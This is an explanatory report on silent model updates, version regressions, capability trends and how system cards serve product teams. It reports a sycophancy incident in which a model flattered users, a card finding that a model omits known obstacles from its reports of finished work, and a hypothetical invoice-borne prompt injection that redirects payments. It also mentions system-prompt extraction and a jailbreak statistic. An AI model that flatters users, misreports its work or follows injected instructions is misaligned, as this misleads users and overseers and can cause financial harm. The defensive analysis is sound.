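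The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive response from users. The user trial could not easily have caught the problem because people often like being agreed with, which was also a weakness of the new reward signal.

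Users noticed the change quickly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded there was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the new weights, the new weights with an emergency prompt, and the old weights again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle.

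Outsiders had trouble telling whether training or the system prompt had caused the flattery. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt, compared it with the one in use after the rollback and found changes that could explain the behavior. OpenAI attributes the flattery to training and describes the prompt change as a stopgap, so the changes the hacker reported may have been part of the fix.

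### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic, August and September 2025

A few months later, Claude's answers got worse even though Anthropic had not changed the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first began on 5 August, when the router started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected far more than others, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay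 there.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration on 25 August. It occasionally gave high probabilities to words that made no sense in context, so someone who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer. It affected Sonnet 4 and two Opus models on Anthropic's own API.

The third was in the software that picks each word. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates, which were spread across many chips. Under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until late August 2025, when Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and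 suspected that it affected two other models.

Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

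Pinning a snapshot would not have helped. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change. This may have been true of the weights, but results differed greatly between platforms. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other two bugs affected neither platform. The repair, which replaced the approximate method with an exact one, could also change results slightly. Anthropic warned that in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting their sampling settings.

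### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the third incident to three changes in the software around the model. These changes affected Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The weights and the API worked normally.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program and let people switch back. Most users kept the new default. Many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

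The second change, on 26 March, had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once when a session resumed after a break of more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software deleted it again on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored text from earlier requests, which is probably why some people hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

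This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April. Some customers routinely use old, idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) writes that he had eleven such sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones. Tests that used only short, new sessions would never have triggered the bug.

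The third change came with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

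Anthropic started looking into users' complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. The timing of the changes also made the pattern confusing. Two of them overlapped for almost two weeks, then none was active from 11 to 15 April, and then the third began. A customer who used Claude Code in late March, on 13 April and on 18 April could have seen it get worse, recover and get worse again without choosing a different model.

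Whether this affected a product depended on how its developers built it. If the invoice firm had called the API directly with its own prompt and effort setting, its invoice reader would not have been affected. If it had used the Claude Agent SDK, the reader could have been affected even with a pinned model. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with the facts if "model" means the weights, but Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed when it changed the default effort, and users found the product worse.

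Public accounts of the incidents since August 2026 are much shorter. The image bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna resembles one OpenAI fixed in GPT-5.4 on 13 March, eight days after releasing that model. In March it told customers they did not need to do anything, although the fix could improve results on some images. On 27 October, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into a possible problem with GPT-6.1 Sol in the API. The first notice gave no cause and did not specify whether the answers were worse, slower or failing to arrive.

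### Why providers change models in place

Safety is the strongest reason to change a model without changing its name. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, it could reach them only by changing the model they already used, since someone in a crisis will not look for a new version. Quick reversals have a similar justification. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot after less than a week because automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

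Speed and cost are more common reasons for changing a model without renaming it. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API by improving the software that runs it, and stated that the weights had not changed. Few customers would have wanted to wait for a new model name to get the faster version. DeepSeek's update of October 2026 shortened the model's outputs and running time, which lowers the cost of each task. Anthropic's caching change in March was also supposed to save users money, and hardly anyone would have noticed the change without the bug.

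Providers also want to improve a model's manner without making millions of people choose between versions. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced teaser phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…", and most ChatGPT users were probably happy that they didn't have to ask for this. The owners of an invoice reader, by contrast, have tested particular outputs and written software that depends on them, so they may prefer a known flaw to an unannounced improvement.

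Changes in place are therefore much easier to justify for a chatbot than for an API, and most providers recognise this by offering API customers fixed versions. But even for an API, it is hard to decide which changes are justified. When OpenAI fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Luna, the invoice firm had to repeat its tests, but without the fix its system would have stayed the same and misread more invoices.

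## What is lost and what is gained when a new version replaces an old one?

A new version of a model usually does better than the old one on average, but it also fails at some things the old one did correctly. The first study to draw wide attention to this compared two versions of GPT-4 in 2023. The argument about its results is still useful because the two sides counted different things as a loss.

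### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. When the models were asked to think step by step and say whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

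All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, which are not prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In its worked answers, the March version often listed the possible divisors and stated that none divided the number, without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

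Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and added 500 composite numbers to the primes. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which earns a score of about 50% when half the numbers are prime. The March version can't have been guessing "prime" every time, or it would also have scored about 50%. The two tests probably gave different results because of how the researchers chose the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, and about 95% of the composites in their range have one. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, most of which are divisible by two, three or five, and the March version could apparently recognise these.

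The June version had also stopped showing its working, even though the prompt asked for steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Writing out the steps had substantially raised the March version's score, which was only 59.6% without them.

In the coding test, the researchers sent the answers to 50 easy programming problems straight to a website that runs and checks code. The share that passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version had started to put three quotation marks before and after its code, probably to make it display nicely in a chat window. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers passed. The new version was better at writing code, but a product that ran its answers directly would have broken.

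Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that a model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for each update, and that later, cheaper fine-tuning changes how the model behaves. They saw changed behaviour in the results, but no evidence of a lost capability. The revised figures support them fully on code. On prime numbers, they were wrong to call the two versions equally bad, but the figures still don't show that the June version had lost an ability, because Chen and colleagues tried only two prompts and another might have made it work through the steps again.

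Chen and colleagues were right that a model update can break products, since a developer's program that worked in March could fail in June. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and write that it is "little comfort to a frustrated ChatGPT user" to hear that the capability still exists but needs a new prompt.

The study compared dated snapshots, so it shows what customers faced when they moved to the next version, not that OpenAI changed a model under a fixed version name. A product pinned to the March snapshot would have kept using it, but OpenAI made old snapshots available for only a few more months, so customers had to move fairly soon.

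Some changes helped one group and hurt another. Between March and June, the share of a set of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, it fell from 78% to 31%. OpenAI presumably wanted both changes. The share of opinion survey questions that GPT-4 answered also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%, which would have ruined the work of a researcher using it to simulate survey responses.

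### Counting what an update breaks

GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell by only 4.2 points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some wrong answers became right, and a larger number of right ones became wrong. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two.

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases the old version got right. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 invoices through both versions of its model. The old version reads 800 correctly. The new one gets 50 of these wrong but reads 110 of the other 200 correctly, so its total is 800 − 50 + 110 = 860. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 86%, and the negative flip rate is 50/800, or 6.25%.

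The firm could work this out only by comparing the two versions' results on each invoice, not from the two accuracy figures. If the new version gets 860 invoices right and 140 wrong, anywhere from none to all of those 140 errors could be on invoices that the old version read correctly, so the negative flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 17.5%.

The 50 losses may also matter more than you would expect from their number. By the time of the update, the clerk probably knows which suppliers' invoices cause trouble and checks those carefully. Most of the 110 gains are on invoices she was already checking, so they save no time until she notices the improvement and stops. She is less likely to check the 50 invoices with new errors, because the old version handled them correctly.

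### Flip rates in small open models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured negative flips in six updates from four families of open models. It used six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The table gives the negative flip rates for five of the updates on four of the benchmarks. Sheng and Lu treated the sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was so much stronger.

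| Update | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | GSM8K (easier maths) | MATH (harder maths) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% |

Average accuracy rose in 19 of these 20 cases. The most extreme case is Mistral on the harder mathematics problems, where the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old version had solved but still scored 1.8 points higher overall. The new Gemma gained 35.6 points on the easier problems and failed only 32 of the 657 the old version had solved.

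The multiple-choice rates are probably high partly because of luck. The models had to choose an option without any working, and the old versions were right only 28% to 42% of the time. Some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new version would not necessarily repeat.

Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that a developer could calculate while a product is running. On multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, the best sign was low confidence, where the new model assigned a low probability to its own answer. On MMLU-Pro, a randomly chosen flip had an 82% to 85% chance of having lower confidence than an answer that had stayed correct. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two versions often helped as well, for example by measuring how much more probability the new model assigned to its answer than the old model did. No sign was best for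 every task or every update.

These signs are less useful in practice than they appear, because the 82% to 85% applies only if someone already knows which of the old answers were right. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In three examples that used a comparison between versions, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points, because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one had got right.

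All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They wrote out their steps on the mathematics problems, but none used a separate reasoning phase before answering. Sheng and Lu chose open models because their signals require access to a model's internal numbers, which providers of closed models don't expose. The invoice firm therefore couldn't use most of these signals with a commercial API, and the flip rates may not apply to the model it calls.

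Losses can also be concentrated in one subject. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 questions ten times each. The newer Llama got worse at physics and the newer Qwen at law, though both improved overall. An invoice reader could also improve on average but get worse at invoices from one country. The firm should therefore sort its lost cases by supplier and language before it decides how serious they are.

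### Flips in stronger commercial models

The best evidence on stronger models comes from Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They gave 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked each question 50 times, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably worse if the chance of a correct answer dropped by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. The table shows shares of all questions, so the figures are lower than negative flip rates would be for the same losses.

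| Update | Test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
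| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row had both gains and losses. Whether a new version is an improvement can also depend on which version the customer used before. On hard mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5 but 3.2 points above GPT-5.4, so customers who upgraded directly from GPT-5.4 saw a gain.

The drop in following instructions is much like the quotation-mark problem of 2023. The official checking software has a strict setting and a loose one that allows superficial differences in format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the strict setting but only 0.04 points below on the loose one. A person reading the answers might not have noticed the change, but the invoice firm's accounting software could reject them.

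Cost also changed, which accuracy scores alone don't show. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% more than GPT-5.5 on the instruction test.

These rates are probably higher than most products would see. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. They rejected MMLU-Pro because only 2 of 30 sample questions met that condition. If a model reads nearly all of the firm's invoices correctly every time, an update has fewer borderline cases to affect.

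Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied a task closer to office work, grading how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. They compared the models' grades with those of human assessors, keeping the prompts the same and changing only the model version.

When the prompt asked for a grade directly, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. Yu and colleagues report that 28.0% of the old model's correct grades became wrong. This fits their accuracy figures only if it is a share of all grades, which would mean the new model got about half of the previously correct grades wrong. The same update improved accuracy on both sets when a second prompt had the model first answer a list of questions about each passage,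 so the harm depended on the combination of prompt and model.

Small updates did much less damage. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which Google released three weeks apart, only 2.3% of the direct grades went from right to wrong. That is reassuring for the invoice firm if it moves up one version at a time, but it still means 23 new errors in every 1,000 cases. Going back to an old model can also introduce errors. The update from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of the grades from right to wrong, whereas a return to Llama 3 would have done so for 21.8%.

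Developers can reduce flips by training a new model to stay closer to the old one's correct answers, but customers of a commercial API can't do this themselves.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Gains can be as hard to predict as losses. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities they called emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that with an emergent ability, a model does no better than chance at the task until it reaches a certain size, after which larger models do far better. Examples in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) include multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The same paper mentions a concern that Ganguli and colleagues raised in 2022, that if abilities appear without warning, dangerous ones could too.

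A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. If a test records only whether a model's score is above a pass mark, the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at that mark, even when the underlying score rises steadily with the model's size.

The invoice reader has the same problem with bank account numbers. A German international account number has 22 characters, and a payment needs all of them to be right. If a model reads each character correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole number right with probability p²². At 90% per character, it gets about 10% of account numbers right. At 95% it gets 32%, and at 99% it gets 80%. For the firm, an improvement of nine points per character would turn a useless feature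 into a nearly usable one.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the sudden jumps became smooth curves when they used a continuous measure, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer. They accepted that some jumps could be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abilities that appear sharply, even when measured by the probability of the correct next token, and at random points during training. The researchers could also bring out some abilities before they appeared naturally by altering a few of a model's attention heads, the parts that relate words in a text to one another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different random starting points often fell into two groups,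 one good at longer sums and one bad. A series of models of increasing size could therefore show smooth or sudden improvement, depending on which group each model happened to fall into.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some sudden abilities but not all of them. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings. Sudden and gradual improvement are partly compatible, since a model could learn many small skills abruptly and still improve smoothly on average.

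A jump matters to a product team even if it comes only from the scoring, because the team can't send a payment to an account number that is almost right. But the team can often predict such a jump if it also records the share of correct characters. A rise from 95% to 98% per character would double the share of usable account numbers, from 32% to 64%. The team would have no such warning of an ability that really does appear all at once.

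### How quickly stated limits expire

Statements about what a model can do usually stay roughly true of its successors, apart from the flips, but statements about what it can't do may become false with the next release. When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, they reported a best score of 8%. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Fable had tools, which may account for part of the difference, but describing the exam as out of reach for AI would now be badly wrong.

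METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, mostly on software tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. The paper estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) had put the doubling time at about seven months, or a little over a threefold increase a year.

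If the current pace continues, in about seven months models will be able to complete software tasks four times as long as those they can complete today. A product team that writes "the model cannot do this" in a planning document should therefore include the model version and the date, and retest the claim when a new version comes out.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both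 are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in horizons may therefore have come from the easier steps.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR (2026) reported in January that its updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The November result of 27 hours comes partly from new and harder tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of one hour.

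A long horizon doesn't mean that a team can hand over tasks of that length, because the model may still fail half of them. In METR's 2025 study, the horizons for 80% success were about a fifth as long, and models did much worse on messy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, and it compares different kinds of tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a limit may remain in a team's own work after it disappears from a benchmark.

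Descriptions of what models can't do also go out of date at different speeds. Epoch AI found evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models to improve. It warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

### When old precautions stop working

Teams often build workarounds for a model's limits, and keeping them can hurt performance after an update removes those limits. Suppose a firm's first model couldn't read images, so the firm converted its scanned invoices to text. If it kept the converter after moving to Gemini 2.5 Pro, its accuracy could be almost 29 points lower than if it gave the model the images directly, judging by Berghaus and colleagues' comparison. The firm might then wrongly conclude that the new model was hardly better than the old one.

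Prompts can have the same effect. The direct grading prompt that Yu and colleagues tested reproduces a design that other researchers had developed on an early version of GPT. They examined why newer versions of Gemini Flash got some grades wrong that earlier versions had got right. With this prompt, the most common problem was that the newer model gave too much weight to one detail (31.3% of cases). In another 13.9%, it applied the criteria too strictly. These percentages are approximate because Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the versions under study, categorized the cases, and the researchers checked only a sample of 50.

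Suppose a firm uses a model to extract data from invoices. The old version tended to invent missing dates, so the firm added a strong warning to the prompt to leave out any doubtful date. A new version that follows instructions more closely might leave out every date with a smudge on it. The firm should test new versions both with and without the old workarounds.

An update is more dangerous if a safeguard relied on the old model being unable to do something. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in tiny, pale grey text on an invoice to replace the supplier's bank account number with another. The old model couldn't read text that small, so the trick failed and nobody at the firm thought about it. A new model with better vision can read the instruction and might follow it. The new model's higher score for reading small print would be accurate, but the firm would be less safe.

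Permissions can cause the same problem. The firm may have given the model access to its payment system to look up past invoices, without blocking transfers, because the old model never got through all the steps of making one. An updated model could complete a transfer without any change to the firm's software. Before each update, the team should therefore list the actions it has relied on the model being unable to complete, and block them with controls, such as an account that can read payment records but can't send money.

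### Removing an ability on purpose

Developers sometimes deliberately make a model worse at something. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%.

Customers who compared the two released versions would have seen only a large improvement. The loss appears in Moonshot's own comparison, between the model's score and what it would have scored with the material left in. Leaving the material out doubled the share of hacking tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

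Removing hacking material from Kimi's training data lowers the ability itself, while the refusals that GPT-4 learned in 2023 leave the ability in place. The difference matters because Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so anyone can run the model on their own server without the company's filters. The reduction in ability carries over to every copy of the weights. But someone with the right data could presumably restore much of the ability through training, and the model's score of 81% suggests that it gets most of its hacking skill from elsewhere, probably from being good at programming in general.

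The removal also affects legitimate users. A security team looking for weaknesses in its own company's systems gets a weaker tool than Moonshot could have supplied. The team still has good reason to update, because the new version is far better than the old one at the same work.

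## What do model cards, system cards and release notes tell a product team?

Model cards, system cards and release notes are useful for deciding what to test before moving a product to a new model. A product team would also like a list of what has got worse, and any of these documents could contain one. But they rarely cover a customer's own task, such as reading invoices, and it is often hard to tell which version of a model they describe.

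### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with every trained model. It would cover the model's intended uses, the data and measures used to evaluate it, and any ethical concerns and caveats. They wanted separate results for different groups of people and different conditions, because a model can score well on average and still fail often for one group. The card would also include the model's version and how it differed from earlier ones. In one of their examples, an early version of a toxic-comment classifier tended to rate harmless comments as toxic if they contained words such as "gay", and a later version did this much less.

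A website that wanted to use the classifier could find its failure rate on that exact task in such a card. A foundation model has no fixed task, so its developers report scores on general benchmarks instead. They also surround the model with filters, which is why several now publish system cards. OpenAI used the term for GPT-4 in 2023. Abraham and Bucknall describe a forty-page card for GPT-5 and one of more than two hundred pages for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

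Providers also publish cards for updates, and these cards may depend on earlier documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduces GPT-5.2 and describes its safety measures as largely the same as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader who wants the full account has to open all three. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for a single update, came out on 7 October, the same day the alias chat-latest moved to a new snapshot. It has sections on vision, hallucinations and what the models do when a search tool is broken.

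### Reading one card with invoices in mind

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, has about 165 pages on dangerous uses, safeguards, alignment and the model's welfare before the chapter on general capabilities. That chapter lists more than thirty tests, mostly in programming, science and office work, but none specifically about invoices.

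Anthropic states its test conditions fairly clearly. Unless it notes otherwise, it tested the final snapshot at maximum effort with default sampling settings, and averaged five trials for the main table. It also says whether it tested Fable or Mythos. These details matter to the invoice firm, which would probably choose a lower effort setting to save money and would be subject to Fable's filters.

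The test closest to the firm's task is GDP.pdf, which has 100 professional tasks involving PDFs from fields such as finance and insurance. Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the grading criteria without tools and 85.1% with them. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 82.7% and 87.1%, so the new model did slightly better without tools and slightly worse with them. A firm that gives its model a tool for cropping images has some reason to check whether the update helps.

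The 85.4% is an average over criteria, not the share of tasks the model got completely right. On a benchmark of legal work, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria on average but passed every criterion on only 19.1% of the tasks. The legal tasks have a median of 56 criteria, far more than an invoice has fields, so the gap between the two figures would be smaller for invoices. The firm still can't tell from the GDP.pdf score how many invoices would need correction.

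Another test, OfficeQA Pro, has 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Databricks, the company behind the test, gave Fable 5 the pages as images and measured 57.9%. The two models share their weights, but the setups also differed in other ways, and Anthropic warns that this score depends heavily on the harness. In the test by Berghaus and colleagues, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with images than with converted text. Whether to convert invoices first probably depends on the documents and the converter, so the firm will have to try both images and text.

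Anthropic warns that "Output quality varies by language" and reports two multilingual benchmarks, but neither would show whether the model reads "1.250" on a German invoice as 1,250. Anthropic also states in the card that Fable 5.1's filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. That gives the firm a reason to test the model on its invoice for laboratory reagents, but no estimate of how often such invoices would trigger the filters.

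The safety chapters contain some of the most useful information. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But when it answered factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Answering from memory is different from reading a page, but this result is still a reason for a team to include invoices with missing dates in its tests, since the model might guess the dates.

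Some cards report directly where a new model is worse than its predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, lists a greater tendency to leave out known obstacles when reporting on finished work. An agent with this tendency might process a batch of invoices without mentioning that it could not open two of them. OpenAI also changed what the models refuse after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. A team that reads only the launch announcement could easily miss both changes.

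Scores in successive cards are hard to compare because the tests change as well as the models. Anthropic reran one test of computer use with corrected tasks, and warns that the new scores replace those in the Opus 5 card. For another test, it used a different model as the grader, which can shift scores by 10 to 25 points even if the models' ranking stays the same. A product team should therefore compare old and new models within one card, where Anthropic has often tested both in the same way, rather than compare scores from different cards.

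Anthropic had replaced the model by 9 November, ten weeks after the date on the card. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Better vision would probably help an invoice reader, but the firm would need to look for evidence in another system card.

### Which version does a card describe?

Even a recent card may change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and its change log listed corrections two days later. Anthropic had printed "Mythos" instead of "Fable" on some charts and given the wrong effort level for the best result on one test. It also rewrote its account of the safeguards around AI development, because a new version of those safeguards passed some requests to an Opus model. Anyone who had saved the first edition now had an outdated description of the system, though the change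 log made this easy to discover.

In August 2026 OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use. The new version's card calls it the August version, and calls the one still running in OpenAI's Codex and Work products the July version. These labels are a sensible way to avoid confusion, but a developer has to know that the month matters. OpenAI also says it ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way. Those tests wouldn't cover the setup of a firm that pays for more reasoning.

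Outside testers have a similar problem, since they usually start before the product is finished. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several variants with the same weights but different safeguards. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused every request from the start. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" would therefore have been true or false depending on the variant and the week.

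### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how well outsiders can connect such documents to the models people use. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that run other companies' models. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement dates and safety evaluations. The hosts got four questions of their own.

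One person did all the scoring, using only public documents and ordinary API access. Each score links to a source, an access date and a quotation, with more than 270 pieces of evidence in total. Where documents had changed, the rater looked at archived copies from up to a year earlier. A co-author who had not done the scoring then checked whether the evidence supported the scores and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. For questions on which every company scored zero, the team searched for counterexamples. These checks are reassuring, but no second person scored everything independently, a step Abraham and Bucknall leave for later work.

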